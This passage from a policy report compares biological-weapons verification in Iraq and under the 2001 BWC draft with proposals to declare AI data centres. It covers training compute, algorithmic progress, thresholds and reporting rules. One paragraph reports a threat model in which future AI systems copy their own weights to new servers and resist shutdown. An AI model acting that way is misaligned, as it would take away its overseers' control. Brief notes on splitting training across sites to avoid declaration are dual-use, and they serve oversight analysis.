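Several of the inspectors from these visits, including Kelly, also worked in Iraq, under very different rules. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to declare and give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations on everything except nuclear weapons. Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991, Iraq admitted to some military research but said the work was defensive.

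Iraq declared Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as a civilian factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made by growing micro-organisms in tanks. But Iraq had built it to produce anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. The cover story was plausible because both kinds of production need fermenters. Inspectors who visited in 1991 doubted Iraq's account but could not disprove it, and the plant stayed open for years. Even with stronger powers than any treaty gives, they could not establish what the declared site was for through access alone.

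The proof came largely from paperwork. To grow bacteria in bulk, a producer needs growth media, powdered nutrients that are dissolved in water. Iraq bought most of its media abroad, and the sellers had records. By early 1995 UNSCOM had established that Iraq imported nearly 40 tonnes in 1988 alone, although its hospitals, which use media to diagnose infections, needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Much of it had come in drums of 25 kilograms or more, while hospitals normally buy small packs because the powder spoils after opening. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of the media. Iraq said that the health ministry had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed media sent to provincial hospitals.

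In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably bought the missing growth media for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

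Accounts of the episode differ in emphasis. Kelly, in his chapter for VERTIC, wrote that Iraq kept up its denials until a significant defector came forward. Smithson credits the inspectors and argues that they disproved the common belief that biological inspections cannot work. Iraq first admitted the programme existed five weeks before Kamel left, which supports Smithson's account, but it denied having weapons until the defection, as Kelly's account suggests.

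### Why counting the media worked

UNSCOM succeeded by counting growth medium, whereas counts of a biological agent itself are nearly useless. Bacteria can regrow from a trace, but they need food as they multiply, and the amount depends almost entirely on the final quantity of bacteria. A producer who begins with a single vial needs about as much growth medium for a tonne of culture as one who begins with a thousand vials. At 30 grams of powdered medium per litre, a common strength, 17 tonnes would make about 570,000 litres of culture. That is the volume of liquid culture, not of finished agent, but it is far more than Iraq's hospitals needed to diagnose infections, since they would have taken 85 years to use that much powder.

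The method relied on conditions that had little to do with biology. Iraq could not easily make the media itself, so it had to buy them from foreign companies whose records it did not control. Its lawful demand was also small and easy to estimate. A country with a large pharmaceutical industry could use 17 tonnes without anyone noticing, and one that made its own media would leave no foreign invoices. The count also didn't show directly what the media were for, so inspectors inferred the purpose from Iraq's failure to give an innocent explanation that fitted the figures.

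Running more copies of a model takes more specialised chips, just as growing more bacteria takes more growth media, however few files or cells the operator started with. Unlike media, which the bacteria consume, chips last for years, so an inspector could look for them. It remains unclear whether foreign suppliers and modest lawful demand would make chips as easy to trace as media.

The missing media were good evidence in 1995 that Iraq had had a biological weapons programme, but the remaining gaps in its accounts were poor evidence in 2003 that it still had weapons. Iraq said that it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had done so in secret and could not show how much it had made or destroyed. Inspectors continued to report unexplained quantities, and before the invasion of 2003 the American and British governments cited such gaps as reasons to think that Iraq still had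 weapons. In 2002 Kelly considered it only "remotely possible" that Iraq had ended its programme. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them in the early 1990s.

Other states would not accept inspections like these. Iraq had lost a war and was under economic sanctions that depended on its disarmament. UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice, take samples, fly over sites, question staff and demand documents, and it still took four years to get the first admission about Al Hakam. Kelly saw little prospect of even a remotely similar system for Russia, which can veto any Security Council decision. The Iraqi case shows what inspectors can achieve against a determined cheat when they have almost unlimited legal powers, but it is weak evidence for what they would achieve on visits that need the host state's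 consent.

### The protocol of 2001

BWC members spent the 1990s looking for a system that ordinary states would accept. In 1993, a group of experts known as VEREX listed 21 possible verification measures. From January 1995, negotiators met in 24 sessions to turn such ideas into a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The talks had stalled by early 2001, and on 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated his own compromise text, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

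Under Tóth's text, each state would have declared its past offensive and defensive programmes once. It would then have declared the following every year:

- its programmes and activities for defence against biological weapons
- certain maximum-containment laboratories
- high-containment laboratories, and containment facilities for plant diseases, that worked with agents or toxins on an agreed list
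- certain production plants

The negotiators aimed to establish what each state was capable of, and largely avoided thresholds based on quantities of agent, partly because agents regrow quickly. The list went further than the yearly forms, which leave out most high-containment laboratories. But Rosenberg pointed out in June 2001 that the text covered only defence facilities above a certain size that carried out certain activities. It required no significant information about drug plants that did not make licensed vaccines, and exempted them from visits.

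A new organisation would have made three kinds of visit. It would have visited declared facilities chosen at random to check that declarations were complete and correct. Other visits would have helped states that asked for assistance, or followed up unanswered questions about a declaration. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, either at a facility or in the field, for instance after an unusual outbreak. According to Rosenberg, half of the members present and voting on an executive council would have had to approve the investigation.

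The organisation could have made at most 120 random visits a year, and at most seven in any one state. The BWC had 144 members at the time, so the average would have been less than one visit per state a year. Suppose a state declared 100 facilities and received the full seven random visits every year. Each site would have a 7% chance of a visit in any year, and about a 52% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.93^10). That is a real risk for a state planning a long illicit programme, but a visit would not necessarily detect the violation, particularly on the terms in the draft.

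| | Visits to Russia, 1992–94 | UNSCOM in Iraq | Random visits in the 2001 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | About 24 hours | None required | At least two weeks |
| Sites | Non-military sites the visitors chose | Any site | Declared sites, chosen at random |
| Samples | Restricted | Yes | No |
| Control of access | Negotiated, with disputes | Inspectors, by order of the Security Council | Host government |

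Two weeks' warning would be enough to remove cultures and documents and to rehearse the staff. Disguising a production hall or a large test chamber would be harder, and visitors to Russia found evidence of this kind even after months of warning. Routine visits would therefore have worked better against big, purpose-built plants than against small laboratories.

### Trial visits

During the 1990s, several governments, including Britain's, held trial visits at their own laboratories and vaccine plants, sometimes with foreign participants. They generally reported that a well-prepared team could reasonably judge whether a site matched its declared purpose, mainly by touring it, talking to staff and looking at records. They also generally reported that the host could protect trade secrets by controlling what the visitors saw. Sampling raised the most concern, because a sample of a company's production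 strain could give away its most valuable property.

The hosts of these trials wanted them to succeed, and none was hiding a weapons programme. The trials are therefore good evidence on cost, inconvenience and confidentiality, and they give some idea of how often inspectors would wrongly suspect a lawful site. They could not measure how often a visit would expose a hidden programme. The figure of one half used for this rate in the earlier worked example remains a guess.

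Exercises in the United States produced less favourable results. Zanders and colleagues cite *House of Cards*, a report that Amy Smithson wrote for the Henry L. Stimson Center in May 2001 after working through the proposed routines with groups of experts. She concluded that the negotiators, to spare the host, had made the visits too light to remove doubts about whether a company was complying. A company might find an ambiguous report more damaging than a thorough inspection. This serious criticism of the draft supports strengthening the visits rather than dropping them.

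### The American objections and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected Tóth's text, the longer draft behind it and any further attempt to negotiate such a document. According to Zanders and colleagues, its main objection was that declarations and visits would not provide the information a government would need to judge compliance, because weapons facilities can be small, temporary and without distinguishing features. It argued that the United States alone might have tens of thousands of relevant facilities, which opened, closed and moved too often for any inventory to stay current. Inspecting even a selection would take an organisation far larger than the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and most of the sites would be in countries unlikely to cheat.

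Supporters of the protocol had answered much of this in advance. Rosenberg's point that the negotiators wanted deterrence, not certain detection, is a fair reply to the first part. She added that the visits would give an innocent state a credible way to clear itself of a mistaken or malicious accusation, and that other governments could learn something from a refusal to let inspectors in. The visits to Biopreparat are also evidence against the claim that inspectors could learn nothing useful, but they don't show that random visits to declared facilities would have worked as well. The American point about small facilities has become stronger as biological work has come to need less space.

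The United States also feared that companies would lose commercial secrets. Inspectors might learn a company's methods during a visit, or a company might have to reveal confidential information to defend itself against a frivolous accusation. Rosenberg replied that the draft had more safeguards than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined and which covered many of the same plants. That treaty allows inspections on demand at any site, while the draft's routine visits involved no sampling and let the host decide how much access to give. The Russian visits in 1994 suggest that the danger to secrets was small, though companies' fear of it was considerable. Kelly believed that the reaction of Pfizer, and later of the American drug industry's association, to those visits contributed to the draft's rejection seven years later.

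The objection about defence secrets is harder to answer. The United States said that if states had to describe their biological defence work in full, it would have to reveal information it needed to keep secret, such as weaknesses in its protection against an attack. If states could leave things out, a cheat could hide a weapons programme in the gap. Washington considered this dilemma impossible to resolve. The draft compromised by exempting certain defence facilities. Rosenberg presented the exemption as a safeguard for secrets but also listed it among the text's weaknesses. Zanders and colleagues add that the United States rejected the draft partly because it did not want to open its own secret defence projects to international scrutiny. Russia had similarly refused to open its military sites in the trilateral talks, though of the two countries, only Russia was known to have inherited an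 illegal programme.

Some of the objections had little to do with inspections. The United States wanted to protect the export controls it operated with a group of other countries, and doubted that the Senate would approve the protocol. Rosenberg replied that the draft contained only suggested guidelines on exports. The European Union and Australia, which usually agreed with the United States on such matters, did not think the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Several other countries shared some of the American concerns but were willing to go on negotiating.

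The negotiations ended anyway, because the other participants would not continue without the United States. At the review conference, which opened on 19 November, the United States proposed alternatives such as stricter national criminal laws, voluntary clarification visits, and UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks. It objected to including facilities in those investigations, although the Sverdlovsk epidemic had started at a facility. Two hours before the conference was due to close, it proposed permanently ending the negotiators' mandate. The other members refused, and the mandate still formally exists.

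### The Working Group since 2022

Members did not agree to discuss verification formally again until December 2022, when their review conference set up the Working Group. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The chair's October 2025 draft proposed another group, open to all members, to develop a verification system. The new group would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and consider mandatory declarations, checks both on and off site, ways to investigate alleged violations, and a possible permanent organisation. The draft treats the existing yearly forms as a complement to verification, not a substitute for it. Members could also volunteer for trial visits run with industry and report what they learned. These visits might improve on the trials of the 1990s if some hosts agreed to conceal a mock violation.

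The United States changed its tone in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, reported that specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be but that none expected it to solve the problem alone. By early December, Fluegel had seen no further action from the administration. He advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and look for practical uses of AI, such as searching public information for signs of a hidden programme or helping poorer countries with their yearly forms.

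The Iraqi case suggests that an AI system might help by comparing trade records, scientific papers and company accounts from many countries to find purchases that declared hospitals and factories do not explain. UNSCOM's staff did this by hand for one country, but they could then return to Iraq, ask where the growth media had gone and report an unsatisfactory answer to the Security Council. An AI system would help its operators choose better questions, but the treaty's members would still have to agree to let someone visit and ask those questions. They would also have to trust a system built by one of the governments under inspection, or by its companies.

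When the Working Group met in August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all members. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly supported the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. On the second day the chair announced that delegations had accepted 90.6% of the text, but this acceptance was provisional, and no paragraph would bind anyone unless the group adopted the whole report. The chair had set aside the most disputed subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting, and economic sanctions. The session ended on 21 August with only a short procedural report, and CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*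 (2026) notes that a seventh revision of the draft followed six days later.

Russia also says it wants inspections. On 23 September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism as a priority, the Russian news agency Interfax reported in *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. In the same message he criticised other countries' military biological work abroad. Russia has not said it would open the military sites it kept closed in the 1990s, and a protocol that excluded those sites would repeat the main gap in the trilateral visits.

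As of early October 2026, the members have adopted none of these proposals. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December, and the review conference follows in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group on verification would report to the 2032 review conference, unless members called a special meeting sooner. In August the chair suggested looking for parts of the package that members could put into effect in 2027 instead.

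## Measurements of how closely AI capability is tied to data centres

UNSCOM could use Iraq's purchases of growth media as evidence because growing bacteria in bulk requires growth media. A declaration of data centres would similarly be informative only about activities that require a large data centre. Training the most capable models still requires one, as does running thousands of copies of a large model. A few copies can run without one and may be enough for some dangerous uses.

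### Training a leading model

Training takes the most hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

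Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Epoch also finds that developers use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. A government inventing new methods in secret would have to hide this extra work too, while one repeating published methods could skip most of it.

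Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by the power available to their computing equipment. In November 2026 the largest were Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects roughly 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By Epoch's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that training one leading model will take more than 4,000 MW by 2030, as reported in T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (2025).

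Companies build sites for many purposes at once, so the size of a site does not show how much power any one model needed, but training compute gives a rough figure. The table lists three compute estimates from Epoch AI and each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The last two columns are calculated from the compute estimates, assuming a 90-day training run on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each chip is assumed to perform 10^15 operations a second at peak, achieve 40% of that over the run, and draw 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

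| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 161,000 | 200 MW |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 21,000 | 27 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 1,900 | 2.3 MW |

Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and the figure for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, as likely. Grok 4 also looks inefficient for its time, because GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the compute. It is fairer to compare GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched its score less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, so the gap in ability between the two may be wider than the gap in their scores.

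None of the three is among the best models of late 2026. By May 2026 the highest scores in the same data were around 159, and Epoch gives no training compute for those models. Training the newest models may well have taken hundreds of megawatts. But a data centre far smaller than the largest ones can train a model that was recently at or near the frontier. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, Horinger has nearly 100,000, almost five times the number in the table for GPT-5.

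### Running many copies, or only a few

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so each copy needs at least 13 chips. In practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts. At that rate, 5,000 copies would take 80,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

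One loaded copy can handle many requests at once, and engineers can shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely. An efficient operator might therefore do the same work with a fraction of that power. The number of chips still limits how much work can be done in total, as in the earlier example of a state with 100,000 of them, so anyone who wants the output of thousands of copies of a large model needs at least one data centre.

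Small models can run almost anywhere. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models with those that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the small models trail the best by a year or less. A copy of the analysis on the Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months on a gaming card costing under $2,500. Epoch warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

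Some harmful uses of AI require running many more copies of a model than others. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which many people can afford, and would not need a site large enough to appear on a declaration. Doing the work of thousands of researchers, or reading the messages of a whole population, would take far more computing, so a declaration could help show who is able to do it.

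Even for large sites, a declaration modelled on the biological forms might name the wrong company, because AI developers sometimes rent sites from one another. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but Epoch AI's sources for the site include an agreement for Anthropic to use it from June 2026. Form A has fields for the responsible organisation and the source of funds. SpaceXAI could fill in both correctly on a data-centre version without revealing which company decides what the chips compute.

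### Training spread over several sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. This requires very fast links, so developers put the chips in one place. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results, so the groups exchange much less data and can be far apart. Barnett cites recent work on these methods by leading AI companies and smaller groups.

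If states agreed to declare every site above 100 MW, a developer could avoid declaration by dividing a 200 MW training run among five 40 MW sites. The run would still need at least as many chips, because splitting it saves no computation. States could therefore require each owner to declare its total capacity across all sites. The developer would then have to either report the five sites or conceal all of them.

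Barnett suggests other remedies, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for the pattern of data transfers that a divided run produces, though he thinks a competent adversary might disguise it. Each remedy would require more intrusive checks on smaller sites.

### Computation after the initial training

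Much recent progress has come from computation after a model's initial training on text. Developers train the model further by rewarding correct answers to problems, then let the finished model compute for longer before it replies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that every model that set a new capability record between October 2024 and late 2025 was one of these "reasoning" models. The record score also rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but reasoning models cannot fully explain this because the change began some months before the first of them appeared.

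Developers can partly trade the computation used to train a model against the computation used to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training reduces the computation needed for each run by a factor of about 10. Developers can also train a model with less computation and run it for longer. A rule that covered only large training runs could miss such a model.

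The trend weakens a declaration of buildings less, because such a declaration covers chips whatever they compute. If a dangerous capability requires a lot of computation each time it is used, anyone using it on a large scale needs a large site, which Barnett notes might already be under monitoring. In that case the capability would stay tied to data centres after training ended. But one user with a single hard problem could instead run a modest cluster for weeks.

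### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, by improving model designs, data and training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and express it as a factor per year. At 3x a year, a model that takes 90 units of compute today would take 30 next year and 10 the year after. Barnett reports published estimates from 3x to 60x a year, so it matters which method produced each figure.

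The estimate of about 3x goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the initial training on text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

Ho and colleagues obtained about 6x with a different method. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

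C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

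The weak point is k, which is based on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, but the third implies 20x, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their range, which includes the uncertainty in each model family, is 1x to 50x. When they measured progress among the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate was 9x.

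A more direct method is to find the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and track how that minimum falls as new models appear. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, the median decline across capability levels was about 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. Results for single levels ranged from 2x to almost 30,000x, so one unusual model can greatly change the estimate. Some of the apparent decline may also come from developers training for the tests, or from newer models using more computation when they run.

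These figures partly measure different things. Later developers can catch up faster than the leaders advance, because they know that a capability is achievable and can train on the output of models that already have it. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew had been trained on other models' output, to isolate the effect of better methods. A government using declarations to watch for a known danger should include such models, because a cheat can use the same shortcut. This is a reason to take rates well above 3x seriously, even though the highest estimates are noisy.

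The gains from better algorithms also appear to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. An average taken from large training runs may therefore overstate what someone with a small site can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might turn to methods suited to small runs. A threshold that restricted large sites could lead them to do so.

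Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance fell by 5x to 10x a year, partly because of cheaper chips and stronger competition. After adjusting for hardware prices, it attributed about 3.2x a year to better methods in open-weight models, with a range of 1.5x to 6.8x. At 3.2x a year, the 5,000 copies that take 100 MW in the example above would need about 10 MW two years later.

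### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes a 100 MW site today, and that chips and the length of the training run stay the same. If better methods cut the power needed by a factor of g each year, training will take a site of 100 ÷ g^t MW after t years. Suppose also that states have agreed to declare every site above 10 MW, which is a tenth of the power needed today.

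| Yearly gain | Power needed after one year | After two years | Months until it falls below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 33 MW | 11 MW | 25 |
| 6x | 17 MW | 2.8 MW | 15 |
| 16x | 6.3 MW | 0.4 MW | 10 |

At 60x a year, the requirement after two years would be about 28 kilowatts, or three servers. Some of the assumptions in this simple example make the threshold look more effective than it would be. New chips do more work per watt, and a developer could halve the power by training for twice as long. However, the evidence on scale suggests that the gains may be smaller at smaller sites, in which case the requirement would fall more slowly.

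The declarations would remain accurate, but after 10 to 25 months they would no longer show who could train the model. States could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but a threshold of 0.4 MW would cover computer rooms at many companies and universities, and each further reduction would add more. The United States objected to the biological protocol in 2001 partly because the country had too many relevant facilities to list. Barnett expects rules based on compute to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for instance once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

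A fixed threshold would still cover the most advanced developers, because they use better methods to build more capable models rather than to save electricity. The first developer to reach a new capability will therefore probably do so at a declared site. Declarations can give other governments early notice of who that developer may be, and a limited period in which few others can follow. They become steadily less informative about older capabilities, including any that turn out to be dangerous.

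Growth in computing capacity can shorten warning time even while AI capability stands still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing their AI systems but keep building data centres, with compute doubling every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years into the pause. In Gan's main example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after about 32 months.

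Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, partly taken from a published scenario, so these dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism would apply to any agreement that required governments to declare data centres without limiting them. A government could fill in each year's form honestly and completely, while the capacity it reported gave other governments less time to respond to a violation.

### Weights that leave the building

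These calculations concern someone who has to train a model. People who obtain finished weights can skip training, and the most common way to obtain them is to download an open-weight model. Epoch AI measured how far such models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher.

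An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, and companies never release some of their closed models, which suggests that the true lag is longer. The lag also varies by subject, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. These lags are short compared with the year between declarations. A state could report in April that it had no site able to train a certain kind of model, and by the following April its laboratories might have been running one for months without adding a building.

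Theft moves capability in the same way. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed common in data centres, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, so an insider could take them from several places. A developer could keep a hidden copy more easily than an outsider could steal one. A state that had stolen a model could truthfully declare that it had no training site. Other governments could learn from its declaration form how many chips it had for running the model on a large scale, but not that it had the model.

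An AI system might also copy itself. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power, move their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He does not think every such system would be dangerous, but expects a dangerous one would be extremely hard to stop after its release. Each copy would still need suitable chips, though the chips' owners might not know it was running on them.

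## Reporting rules for data centres and observation from outside

Governments have already required companies to report on their data centres, although these reports were not intended for foreign rivals. The United States introduced a requirement to report large computing clusters in 2023, and the European Union has collected energy figures from data centres since 2024. Outside researchers have compiled their own lists of data centres from satellite images and public records. A foreign government could check a declaration against such a list, much as it could check Form A against an independent map of BSL-4 laboratories.

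### The American duty to report clusters

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. These requirements are similar to Form A, but without the questions about funding and the work done.

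A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second when training AI. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the order did not say how precise the numbers in those operations had to be. Chips compute faster with less precise numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the threshold was either about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000. xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, opened in 2024 with roughly 100,000, which put it at the threshold if 16-bit operations counted and at twice the threshold if 8-bit operations did. Owners of identical sites could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether they had to report. The order also counted each data centre separately, so a company with clusters just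 under the threshold in several data centres had nothing to report.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal force, according to *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington. That 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024, after a pilot survey of companies earlier that year, the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter and raised the network speed in the definition to 300 gigabits a second.

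The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the instruction to use it for this purpose ended with the order. A legal duty to report is not necessarily more durable than a political promise. The biological forms rest only on such a promise and have lasted since 1986. A government that compiled its international declaration from reports like these could lose its source of information after an election.

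### The European energy returns

The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive covers far smaller sites. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip used earlier, that is 400 H100s, less than a hundredth of the American threshold.

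Under a 2024 European Commission regulation, operators identify each data centre and report its energy consumption, use of available power, temperature settings, water consumption, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy. They do not have to report how many AI chips they have or what the chips compute. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, the kind of site that would interest a foreign government most.

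About 770 data centres reported in the first round, in 2024. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) examined the quality and completeness of their returns. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, they were approximately 36% of the sites that should have reported. This implies that nearly 1,400 sites did not report, although the total number of sites is an estimate. By comparison, 54% of BWC members had filed by August 2025, although nobody can enforce that system.

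The first year of a new scheme is a poor guide to how it will work later, and participation in the biological exchange also began very low. Still, the European figures suggest that a government could sign an agreement to declare its data centres, pass a law to collect the information, and still submit a list with most of the sites missing. The figures give no reason to think that most of the owners who did not report were hiding something.

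Outsiders cannot check individual returns. The directive requires operators to publish their data but makes an exception for trade secrets. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that operators must still send the unpublished figures to the European Commission through their national authorities. The Commission publishes only combined figures, on an online dashboard. A researcher can learn how much electricity a country's reporting data centres use, but cannot compare one site's return with a photograph of its cooling equipment.

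### Companies as the source of a state's declaration

Private companies own most large AI data centres, and a single company may not know everything a declaration would have to cover. In a colocation data centre, the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own machines. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), which lobbies for technology companies, asked the EU to delay the duty to report tenants' equipment until 2026. It said it was still unclear how tenants could share such data with the landlord and how confidential data would be kept secure. A lobby group has an interest in lighter duties, but the difficulty is real. At a rented site such as Colossus 2, a ministry would have to ask both the owner and the tenant to find out what the chips were for.

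Companies' public statements can also be premature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a 100 MW site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with dated images. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and the images were consistent with this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The site's expected completion date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

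xAI omitted turbines from the permit process for its first Colossus site. The process covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing turbines. In October a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved. xAI changed what it did because people could see the site from above and complain to an authority with power over the company. A foreign government might have the images but would have no such authority to complain to.

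The American and European schemes provide evidence about honest mistakes, unclear definitions and companies that are slow to report. They don't show whether a government would conceal its own sites, because in both cases the government was asking the questions, or how a company would answer if it expected a rival state to read the form. An exchange of facility information between the United States and China would be a better test. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Their next exchange on AI was due by November. It is unclear whether the two governments have shared any facility information through the talks, and they could warn each other about incidents without doing so.

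### How Epoch AI builds its catalogue

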